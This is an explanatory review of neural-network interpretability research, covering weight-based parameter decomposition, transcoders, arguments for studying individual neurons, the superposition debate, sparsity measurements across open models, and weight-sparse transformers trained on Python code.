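The two ways of splitting the cat and car layer, 2a + 3b, show why this helps. In the split (2, 0) + (0, 3), the second piece can have an importance of 0 on a picture of a cat alone, because its mask doesn't affect the output. In the mixed split, (2.5, 2.5) + (−0.5, 0.5), even a mask of 0.5 on the second piece moves the output from 2 to 2.25, so both pieces need an importance of 1. Both splits are exact, but the mixed one needs two important pieces for this picture instead of one.

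Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

L = 0.5 L_adv + 0.5 L_rand + 0.0002 L_imp + 0.0001 L_freq + 10⁷ L_Δ

The terms have very different natural sizes, so the weights don't indicate their relative importance. The table gives the property that each term encourages.

| Term | What it measures | Property |
|---|---|---|
| L_adv | Change in output under masks chosen to do as much damage as possible | Mechanistic faithfulness |
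| L_rand | Change in output under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| L_imp | Total causal importance | Minimality |
| L_freq | Extra cost for subcomponents that are important on many tokens | Simplicity |
| L_Δ | Average squared size of Δ | Faithfulness to the weights |

Mechanistic faithfulness here means that the important subcomponents are enough to produce the output, no matter which others are present. Braun and colleagues measure changes in the output by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

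The importance term adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents and tokens, and p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, an importance g of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum, so training can use many subcomponents with little penalty. By the end, the same g adds 0.40, which pushes small importances towards zero and makes the sum behave more like a count of nonzero importances.

A rank-one matrix can still be too complicated, because it can be the sum of two mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs. The importance term does not favor separating them. Braun and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent took part in one calculation when its reading was strongly positive and in an unrelated one when it was strongly negative.

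The frequency term is meant to separate such mechanisms. If s is a subcomponent's total importance over a batch of text, the term is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). For one subcomponent that is fully important on 8 tokens, this expression equals 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. For two that are each fully important on 4 tokens, the total is 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6, so splitting reduces the term. The logarithm also has a theoretical basis, because rounding errors in a frequently used subcomponent do damage on more tokens, so an accurate description needs more digits for it. But Braun and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error.

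Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, while a mechanism may span several. VPD can therefore group subcomponents after training, again by looking for a short description. For k groups, the cost is

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where sᵢ is now the number of tokens on which group i is important and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. Naming a group takes log₂ k bits, and α sets the price of each subcomponent that someone would then have to inspect. With 10,000 groups, merging two equally common subcomponents that are important together half the time shortens the description if α is below about 6.6. Braun and colleagues rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents one at a time.

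### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

They tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on The Pile, a large collection of text. More than half of those weights convert tokens into activations and activations back into predictions, and VPD did not decompose them. It divided the other 28 million, in 24 matrices, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were "alive", meaning their average importance was above one in a million, and supplying more subcomponents did not increase the number in use. On average, 205 were important at each token, or 2.1% of those alive.

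The first layer had 3,709 live subcomponents and the second only 848. Braun and colleagues suspect that the second layer's decomposition is partly faulty, in part because the subcomponents in its MLP interact unusually often.

The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents in place. Braun and colleagues used the model's own training curve to determine the pretraining compute recovered. Only the first row includes Δ.

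| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by g | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents add up to nearly the whole model, as they should. Random masks degrade the model more, but they leave about half of each unimportant subcomponent in place. The 12% figure is more relevant to anyone who wants a short explanation, because it comes from keeping only the roughly 205 important subcomponents.

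Braun and colleagues say they could almost eliminate the error in that row by training for it directly. They chose not to because the subcomponents could then reproduce the outputs without capturing the model's own steps. That choice is reasonable if the harsher tests do ensure faithfulness, but masks designed to do damage can still make the output useless.

They compare these results favourably with the 10% that Gao and colleagues recovered with a sparse autoencoder in GPT-4, because that autoencoder replaced only one layer. But the measure penalises stronger models more, and GPT-4 is far stronger than a model with 67 million weights, so we can learn little from the two percentages about which method is better.

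The results for attention are more distinctive. For each pair of tokens, an attention head computes a score that determines how much information moves from the earlier token to the later one. A query matrix reads the later token's activation, x, and a key matrix reads the earlier token's, x′. Once both matrices are split into subcomponents, the score is a sum over pairs, with one query subcomponent c and one key subcomponent c′ in each:

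score = Σ (V_c · x)(U_c · U_c′)(V_c′ · x′)

This leaves out an adjustment for the distance between the tokens. The middle factor comes from the weights alone, so it applies to every text, like the connections between transcoder latents. In the second layer, 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents were alive, so there are at most 720 pairs to examine.

One pair of subcomponents in that layer directs attention to the tokens just before the current one. The two are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and both act in several heads at once. When Braun and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing most of the others had little effect. Another query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and combines with a key subcomponent for the word "it" to detect phrases such as "it is". Researchers who treat each head as a unit could easily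 miss mechanisms like these, because no single head contains them.

### How it compares with transcoders

Braun and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, either with transcoders or with the important VPD subcomponents, and measured the rise in loss. Active parts are hard to count fairly because an MLP has two matrices, each with its own subcomponents, whereas a single latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. They therefore counted in three ways: active parts per matrix or transcoder, active parts needed to rebuild one MLP's output, and the total number of weights in the active parts. VPD had lower loss than the transcoders at a given sparsity by all three measures.

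But they had trained the transcoders in the usual way, to match each layer's output, whereas VPD is trained on the model's final output. When they also trained transcoders on the final output, VPD no longer did better. At 16 active latents per layer, one set of transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, while VPD raised it by about 0.42.

These transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations containing errors from earlier transcoders. When Braun and colleagues swapped the conditions, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 for the first set and by 1.6 to 2.2 for the second. With VPD, the rise stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. The researchers infer that the transcoders trained with errors had learned to compensate for them instead of copying each MLP. They regard VPD's higher loss under matched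 conditions as a consequence of faithfulness.

That reading is plausible, but the comparison was uneven. VPD trains with masks on random selections of matrices, so its training covered many mixtures of intact and altered layers, while each transcoder's training covered only one condition. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million. A fairer comparison would use transcoders trained for longer and under mixed conditions.

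Braun and colleagues compared how easy the parts are to interpret with a test called intruder detection. They gave a language model several texts that activate a given latent or subcomponent, plus one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

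VPD tied on this test only after importances below 0.1 were discarded, which greatly improved its scores. The filter is defensible, because applying it to the model raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. A tie still gives no reason to prefer decomposing weights over decomposing activations. The case for VPD depends on whether its parts are closer to the model's own steps, and on its ability to divide both attention and MLPs.

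### What the subcomponents leave unexplained

VPD has not been tried on anything close to a commercial model. The Gemma 3 models with published sparse dictionaries go up to 27 billion parameters, about 400 times the size of the VPD test model. The settings also need tuning for each new model, particularly the weight on importance and the two learning rates, one for the decomposition and one for the damaging masks. Braun and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger network to predict causal importance, and perhaps more steps to search for damaging masks.

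Researchers also lack a principled way to measure how simple a subcomponent is. They use rank and frequency as stand-ins, but rank fails in some cases. In one theoretical network, 64 separate circuits fall into groups of eight, and each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. The frequency term was designed to handle such failures, but there may be others that nobody has noticed. A more basic problem is that even when only a few weights are in use, explaining what they compute may take a long description.

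This makes some of the public claims for the method look too strong. Goodfire, the company where the method's four core developers work, says in an explainer that subcomponents can be trusted to reflect "real, computational structure" if they add up to the network, preserve its behaviour, are simple, and are each important for only a few inputs. The technical paper makes a weaker claim, that components with such properties are strong candidates for the network's mechanisms.

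Braun and colleagues also used the subcomponents to draw attribution graphs, for example to trace how the model predicts a gendered pronoun. Each graph estimates how strongly each subcomponent influenced each later one on a particular text, but it does not give the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The estimates also rely on gradients, which can be misleading. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change hardly affects it, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing an earlier subcomponent might redirect the attention completely.

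The missing functions depend largely on the neurons. Subcomponents add up within a weight matrix, but their sum then passes through a nonlinearity. Suppose one subcomponent contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −1. Together they produce an output of 1, but alone the first would produce 2 and the second would produce 0. The effect of the second therefore depends on whether the first is present. In the worst case, researchers would have to study a huge number of combinations of subcomponents.

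Braun and colleagues roughly estimated how often this happens by measuring how strongly pairs of subcomponents feed the same neurons on the same tokens. In the first layer, most pairs scored low. Many of the high scores came from subcomponents that VPD had already grouped together, or from a small number that interacted with almost everything. The measure does not include how these interactions affect the model's output, so the results are only weak evidence that the calculations inside the neurons will be manageable.

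## The case for the network's own neurons

Anyone who decomposes a network's weights eventually has to explain its neurons, and several groups have asked whether it would be better to start with them. Anthropic had rejected that option in 2023 because the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

Neurons reproduce the network exactly, with no reconstruction error. Finding them doesn't require training a second network, and repeating the analysis gives the same neurons. Arora and colleagues add that researchers can follow neurons throughout a model's training, whereas learned dictionaries need extra computation at each stage. But a complete listing of a network's arithmetic has most of these advantages too, so the case for neurons depends on whether people can understand them.

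Most current language models use gated neurons, which are slightly more complicated than ReLU neurons. A gated neuron takes two readings of the incoming activation x, passes one of them through a nonlinearity called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero, so the reading g · x works as a gate. With a gate reading of 3, the neuron's activation is 5.7 if the other reading is 2, and −5.7 if it is −2. With a gate reading of −3, the activations in those two cases are only −0.3 and 0.3.

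The neuron then multiplies its activation a by w, a fixed list of numbers from a matrix called the down projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. A strongly negative activation adds a multiple of −w, which can mean something quite different from w, so some researchers study each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and call them poles. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" and uses neurons to detect harmful text and steer models.

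### Circuits built from neurons

Earlier comparisons with autoencoders often used an MLP's output, the sum of a × w over all its neurons, and treated each number in that sum as a unit. But no nonlinearity acts on those numbers separately, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to mean anything. The activations before the down projection do have a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues compared both the outputs and these activations with autoencoder latents in the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

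Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured the preference, m, as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. A circuit here is a small set of units that should account for that preference. To test one, they replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average value over many sentences, and then did the reverse, replacing only the units inside it:

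faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every unit is replaced by its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the units outside it should not contribute. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above the alternative, and the model with nothing intact scores them equally. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.8 points and the rest of the model alone gives 0.2, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95 and its completeness is 0.05.

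Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. That removed most of the autoencoders' advantage, and a better way of choosing neurons removed the rest. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's importance by averaging gradients at several points between its activation on "The parents" and its activation on "The parent", but the estimates are noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a number that is fixed for a given sentence. If SiLU turns 3 into 2.86, for example, RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.95. This approximation affects only the choice of neurons, because the final test runs the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved circuits made of autoencoder latents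 only slightly or not at all.

At least some of the neurons' poor reputation therefore came from the tools used to study them. The comparison used one set of published autoencoders, though results were similar in two Gemma 2 models. A better dictionary might outperform the neurons again. Subject-verb agreement is also an unusually simple task.

A more demanding task is to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Automatic tracing found 257 important neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model with cross-layer transcoders. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.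 Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do what their labels suggest, but they provide much less information about the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose grouping neurons automatically, which would bring back some of the choices that using neurons was supposed to avoid.

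### The dispute over the evidence for superposition

Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, who worked on many of the original examples at OpenAI, now thinks that he and others misread them. One example is a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that Cammarata found the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, though its activation alone still would not distinguish a cat from a car.

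Another example introduced the idea of superposition to the field. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They concluded that the network was saving space by storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later layers could read to recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads the combination, as that explanation requires. He also never saw another circuit like it and says he knows of no published one.

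The last layer of Inception v1 had also seemed full of arbitrary mixtures, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one car neuron in place of several for different kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that smaller networks will pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

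His alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually adds related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Under superposition, the network groups patterns in a neuron because they don't interfere with one another, so researchers who learn one of them can infer almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, people should be able to follow the steps that connect a neuron's patterns.

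The risk is that a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two ideas. Watching neurons during training makes the account easier to test, because the intermediate steps should appear in the right order. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked, but a stronger test would have people predict a neuron's next offshoot before it appears.

Even if Cammarata is right about all the early image circuits, superposition can still occur elsewhere. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two numbers. Linsefors expects superposition only in the residual stream, partly because compression is more necessary there. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons write to a stream of 768 numbers. Linsefors also argues that superposition in both the stream and the neurons would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors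 would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

Her remaining argument is that parameter decomposition found fewer live subcomponents in the MLPs of a small language model than there were neurons. If each subcomponent is one mechanism, the model did not need to fit more mechanisms into its MLPs than they had neurons. This argument is only as reliable as the decomposition, and its developers suspect that their results for one of the four layers are partly faulty.

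### Does a neuron have one job?

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many also do minor things on the same theme. Around 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. By contrast, in 2023 Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

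Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but the definition of success has also changed. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative now counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean, between 80% and 90% of neurons have two clean poles, and even those neurons may each have two unrelated jobs.

The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic but weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it could be said to have one job or several. Cammarata says people should not rely too heavily on the exact percentage, because it depends on such choices. He is more interested in why a neuron combines the things it does.

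Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced some of these judgments with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

For each neuron, researchers traced which earlier neurons drove its strong activations and which later neurons those activations affected. They then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in processing both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

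Defining a job by a neuron's connections is better than judging whether the texts that activate it look alike, because the definition refers to what the network does. But weighting modes by their effect gives rare modes very little weight. This is reasonable for summarising a neuron's usual behaviour, but less so for a safety team looking for something the model almost never does.

The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

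- Detection: a language model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- Simulation: a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the removed activations repaired 73% of the damage that was restorable.
- Synthesis: a model wrote new texts from the description, some of which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

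Detection is the easiest of these. Random text is an easy comparison because a description can be much too broad and still exclude nearly all of it. Even 95% accuracy may not be enough to find rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge will find 95 of the 100 real cases and raise 4,995 false alarms.

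The simulation test is harder, because the predictions have to be good enough for the model to use. Its 73% is measured against a ceiling, so the share of all the damage could be lower. The synthesis result is perhaps the most impressive, since it shows that a description applies beyond the texts the agents worked from, though the description may not cover everything that activates the neuron.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that these results may depend on the texts that the researchers chose. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen, so a good explanation should predict more than people could guess by reading the prompt. The post asks for tests on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests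 "glitch tokens", which are tokens that make models behave strangely. The synthesised texts go some way beyond ordinary data, but only in directions that the description already suggests.

Other researchers doubted how much Cammarata's essay had established. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* gives the reactions that MIT Technology Review reported. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the state of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. The paper by Tigges and colleagues came out after these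 reactions. It answers part of Potts's complaint but hardly affects Hilton's, because describing every neuron would still not explain how billions of connections produce a model's behaviour.

### What neurons write

A neuron that responds to many kinds of text may still have the same effect on the model's output each time. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that makes the model more likely to say "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This effect gives the neuron an obvious meaning, although it looks polysemantic judging by the texts that activate it. An earlier automated description based on those texts does not mention John.

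Shone and Dunlap use a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to turn the list w that a neuron adds to the stream into words that people can inspect. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input of a calculation changes each output. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in text to read out the concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

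Using this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This bears on the worry about mixtures, because a neuron for u in the cat and car example would add both "cat" and "car" every time it fired. The finding comes from researchers at Anthropic, where much of the case against neurons originated.

This approach depends on the lens, however. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some text positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and they have built an improved version that mostly discards them. A lens that outputs words may also miss effects that no word describes, such as a neuron's influence on which positions a later attention head attends to. Knowing what a neuron writes is also not enough to predict when it will activate. The "John" neuron is easy to describe by its effect, but predicting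 its activity would still require a list of the situations in which the model uses "John".

Shone and Dunlap also revisited the two other observations that had led researchers away from neurons. They found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the network, so neurons in different layers may be easier to compare than researchers had thought.

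They did confirm that models spread facts over many neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so people can still understand how the model recalls it. An engineer who wants to remove a fact would still find it easier if, as Braun and colleagues hope, a single weight component held it.

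### How many neurons a token needs

Readable neurons are of limited use if a model needs an enormous number of them for every token. Tigges and colleagues tested how many are needed by keeping only the strongest activations. The experts that process a token have 4,096 neurons per layer, and the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations. Setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They concluded that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd.

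The importance of a 2.9% rise in loss depends on how good the model is. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert losses into training compute, it would be equivalent to losing about half of the pretraining compute of a model with a loss of 2.0, but only about 27% for a weaker model with a loss of 3.5. An average over all tokens can also hide severe damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning by putting back "double-negative" activations, where both of a gated neuron's readings are below zero, so the average loss evidently understates the importance of some activations.

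The sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% budget to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models (those without a router).

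| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 100× | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 23× | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 7× | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 4× | 1.4× |

These results can support either side. The number of neurons needed grows much more slowly than the models do, so larger models are sparser in relative terms. But the absolute number matters to someone who wants to read everything a model does on one token, and 286,000 parts is far too many. The budget also becomes more lenient for stronger models, for the reason given above. If inneratom-ai had held the loss of training compute constant instead, the larger models would probably have needed even more neurons.

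These counts are hard to compare with those of learned decompositions. Parameter decomposition used about 205 subcomponents per token in a small language model, but keeping only those raised the loss by 8.5%. The count also doesn't conflict with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement, because choosing between "is" and "are" involves a small part of what a model does on a token, while the loss depends on all of it.

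Other measurements confirm that neurons in dense models are active more often than autoencoder latents. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that neurons in Gemma 2 2B, a dense model, are active above a threshold 10 to 25% of the time. Small sets of neurons could still control particular behaviours. These neurons often had roles such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic words, and less often represented recognisable concepts.

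Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens to some extent. If an expert receives mostly punctuation, the strongest activations of every neuron in it will fall on punctuation, however those neurons would respond to other text. inneratom-ai checked this in two such models by grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the grouping.

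The check did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose routing depends much less on which token is being processed. They could also fairly reply that the router is part of the model, and that an expert's neurons only process the tokens the router sends them. But their headline figure left out a "shared expert" that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under the original rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

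### Functions that lie across neurons

A network whose neurons are hard to interpret may still have a clear structure along other axes. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) tests for such structure using double dissociation, a method from neuroscience. Two functions are separable if damaging one part of the network harms only the first function and damaging another part harms only the second. The parts can be sets of neurons, sets of directions found by rotating the axes, or sets of directions that need not be at right angles to each other.

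They trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 tasks. They scored how well each kind of part separated two tasks with nothing in common, with deductions for collateral damage. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Each network's nonlinearity was either softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, or tanh, which compresses large positive and negative numbers symmetrically.

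| Kind of part | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing the neurons that seemed most specialised damaged other tasks so much that the score was zero. A search for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised it to only 0.08. Rotating the axes revealed a separation that was not visible in individual neurons, much as rotating u and v back recovers cat and car.

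This is a counterexample to the idea that neurons are always the right parts, but it may not apply to the neurons inside language models. Neurons did reasonably well in the softplus networks, and SiLU resembles softplus more than tanh because it shrinks large negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models, but they used one layer's representation averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, not the activations inside an MLP. They judged the separation by which sentences ended up close together, and didn't remove anything to see what the model could still do.

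Rotated directions improved on neurons even in the softplus networks, which suggests that some functions depend on combinations of neurons that can't be seen by listing neurons one at a time. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata accepts that how much such combinations matter is still an open question.

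## The case for training networks to be sparse

How readable a network's neurons are depends partly on its design and training. Cammarata's redesigned image network had readable neurons where the original did not. In Saha and colleagues' small networks, neurons separated two tasks fairly well with one nonlinearity but not at all with another. Readability was a side effect in both cases, and some researchers would rather make it a goal of training.

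Ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so nothing in it favours keeping one concept in one place. Limiting the number of nonzero weights can create that preference. In the cat and car example, suppose the next layer needs one output for cats and one for cars. If the network stores a and b, the layer can copy them with two nonzero weights. If it stores u and v, the layer needs four, because a = 0.707u + 0.707v and b = 0.707u − 0.707v. Both versions make the same predictions, but storing a and b uses two fewer weights, which is an advantage under a tight limit. The preference depends on what the network computes. If the next layer needed only the sum a + b, storing u would save a weight, and u would arguably be the right part.

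### Sparse activations, circuits and weights

The short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes three easily confused ideas. Activations are sparse when each feature is active only occasionally, circuits are sparse when most features have no connection to most other features, and weights are sparse when most of the network's weights are zero.

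Sparse autoencoders are trained for sparse activations, which don't guarantee sparse circuits. A layer might activate only 10 of its 1,000 neurons at a time, yet have connections from all 1,000 to every one of the 1,000 neurons in the next layer. A person could follow the few active neurons on one text, but an explanation that holds for every text has to account for a million connections. Many of these may be interference weights, which link unrelated features only because their directions overlap.

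Sparse weights guarantee sparse circuits, as long as the neurons and the individual numbers in the residual stream count as the features. Other methods make the connections sparse without changing the model's weights. In *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, for example, two latents either have a connection or have none, so nobody has to choose a cutoff for weak ones. But those latents belong to a replacement network. Weight-sparse training aims to avoid interference weights in the model itself, and its developers accept what they call a "terrible cost" in training to do so.

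### How to train and prune a weight-sparse transformer

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. At each training step, they updated all the weights as usual, then kept the largest in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. Training began with every weight in use, and the share of nonzero weights usually fell to its target over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

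They also mildly limit activations, so that about one in four is nonzero in most parts of the network. A separate table stores how often one token follows another, so the sparse weights don't need to encode these frequencies.

To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. A node in a circuit is a neuron, an attention channel (one number inside an attention head), or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

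Each node gets a switch that is on or off for all texts and tokens. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data. A second round of training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets the price of a node. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the method borrows the gradient of a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues then look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%. They also rescale the circuit's final scores, and say it is unclear whether that is justified in general.

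A circuit that reaches the target with everything else frozen is sufficient for the task. To check that it is also necessary, they freeze only the circuit's nodes. Performance on the task then collapses, even though the circuit contains a tiny fraction of the network's nodes.

### Two circuits in Python code

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It works in two steps:

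1. The first MLP writes two numbers to the residual stream at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. A later attention head uses the detector to decide where to attend, which leads it from the end of the string back to the opening mark. It copies the type from there, and the sign of that number determines which closing mark the model predicts.

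The four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have understood the circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task. Some but not all of its nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training data.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This is a crude way to count, because the average falls as the number of tokens grows. Two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, which is less than the 0.05 that one bracket averages over 20. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat, and a stray opening bracket in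 an earlier comment should make it misclassify a flat list as nested.

Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both worked. The long lists caused mistakes in the full model as well as the pruned circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the removal tests, because the circuit predicted mistakes on inputs that nobody had used to find it.

The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, so these circuits may be unusually clean. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 edges, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without knowing the task.

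### Equal loss at a much higher cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted its training data about equally well. Averaged across tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss.

Their main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. If 20 neurons all connect to the same 20 numbers in the residual stream, they have 400 edges. If nine in ten of those weights are zero, about 40 edges remain. The reader has fewer connections to follow, but the task still involves just as many nodes. So some of the 16-fold difference could come from counting edges instead of nodes.

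Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar ability, a difference that comparisons at equal loss leave out. Hardware is part of the reason. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on everything else, and scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not close the gap completely.

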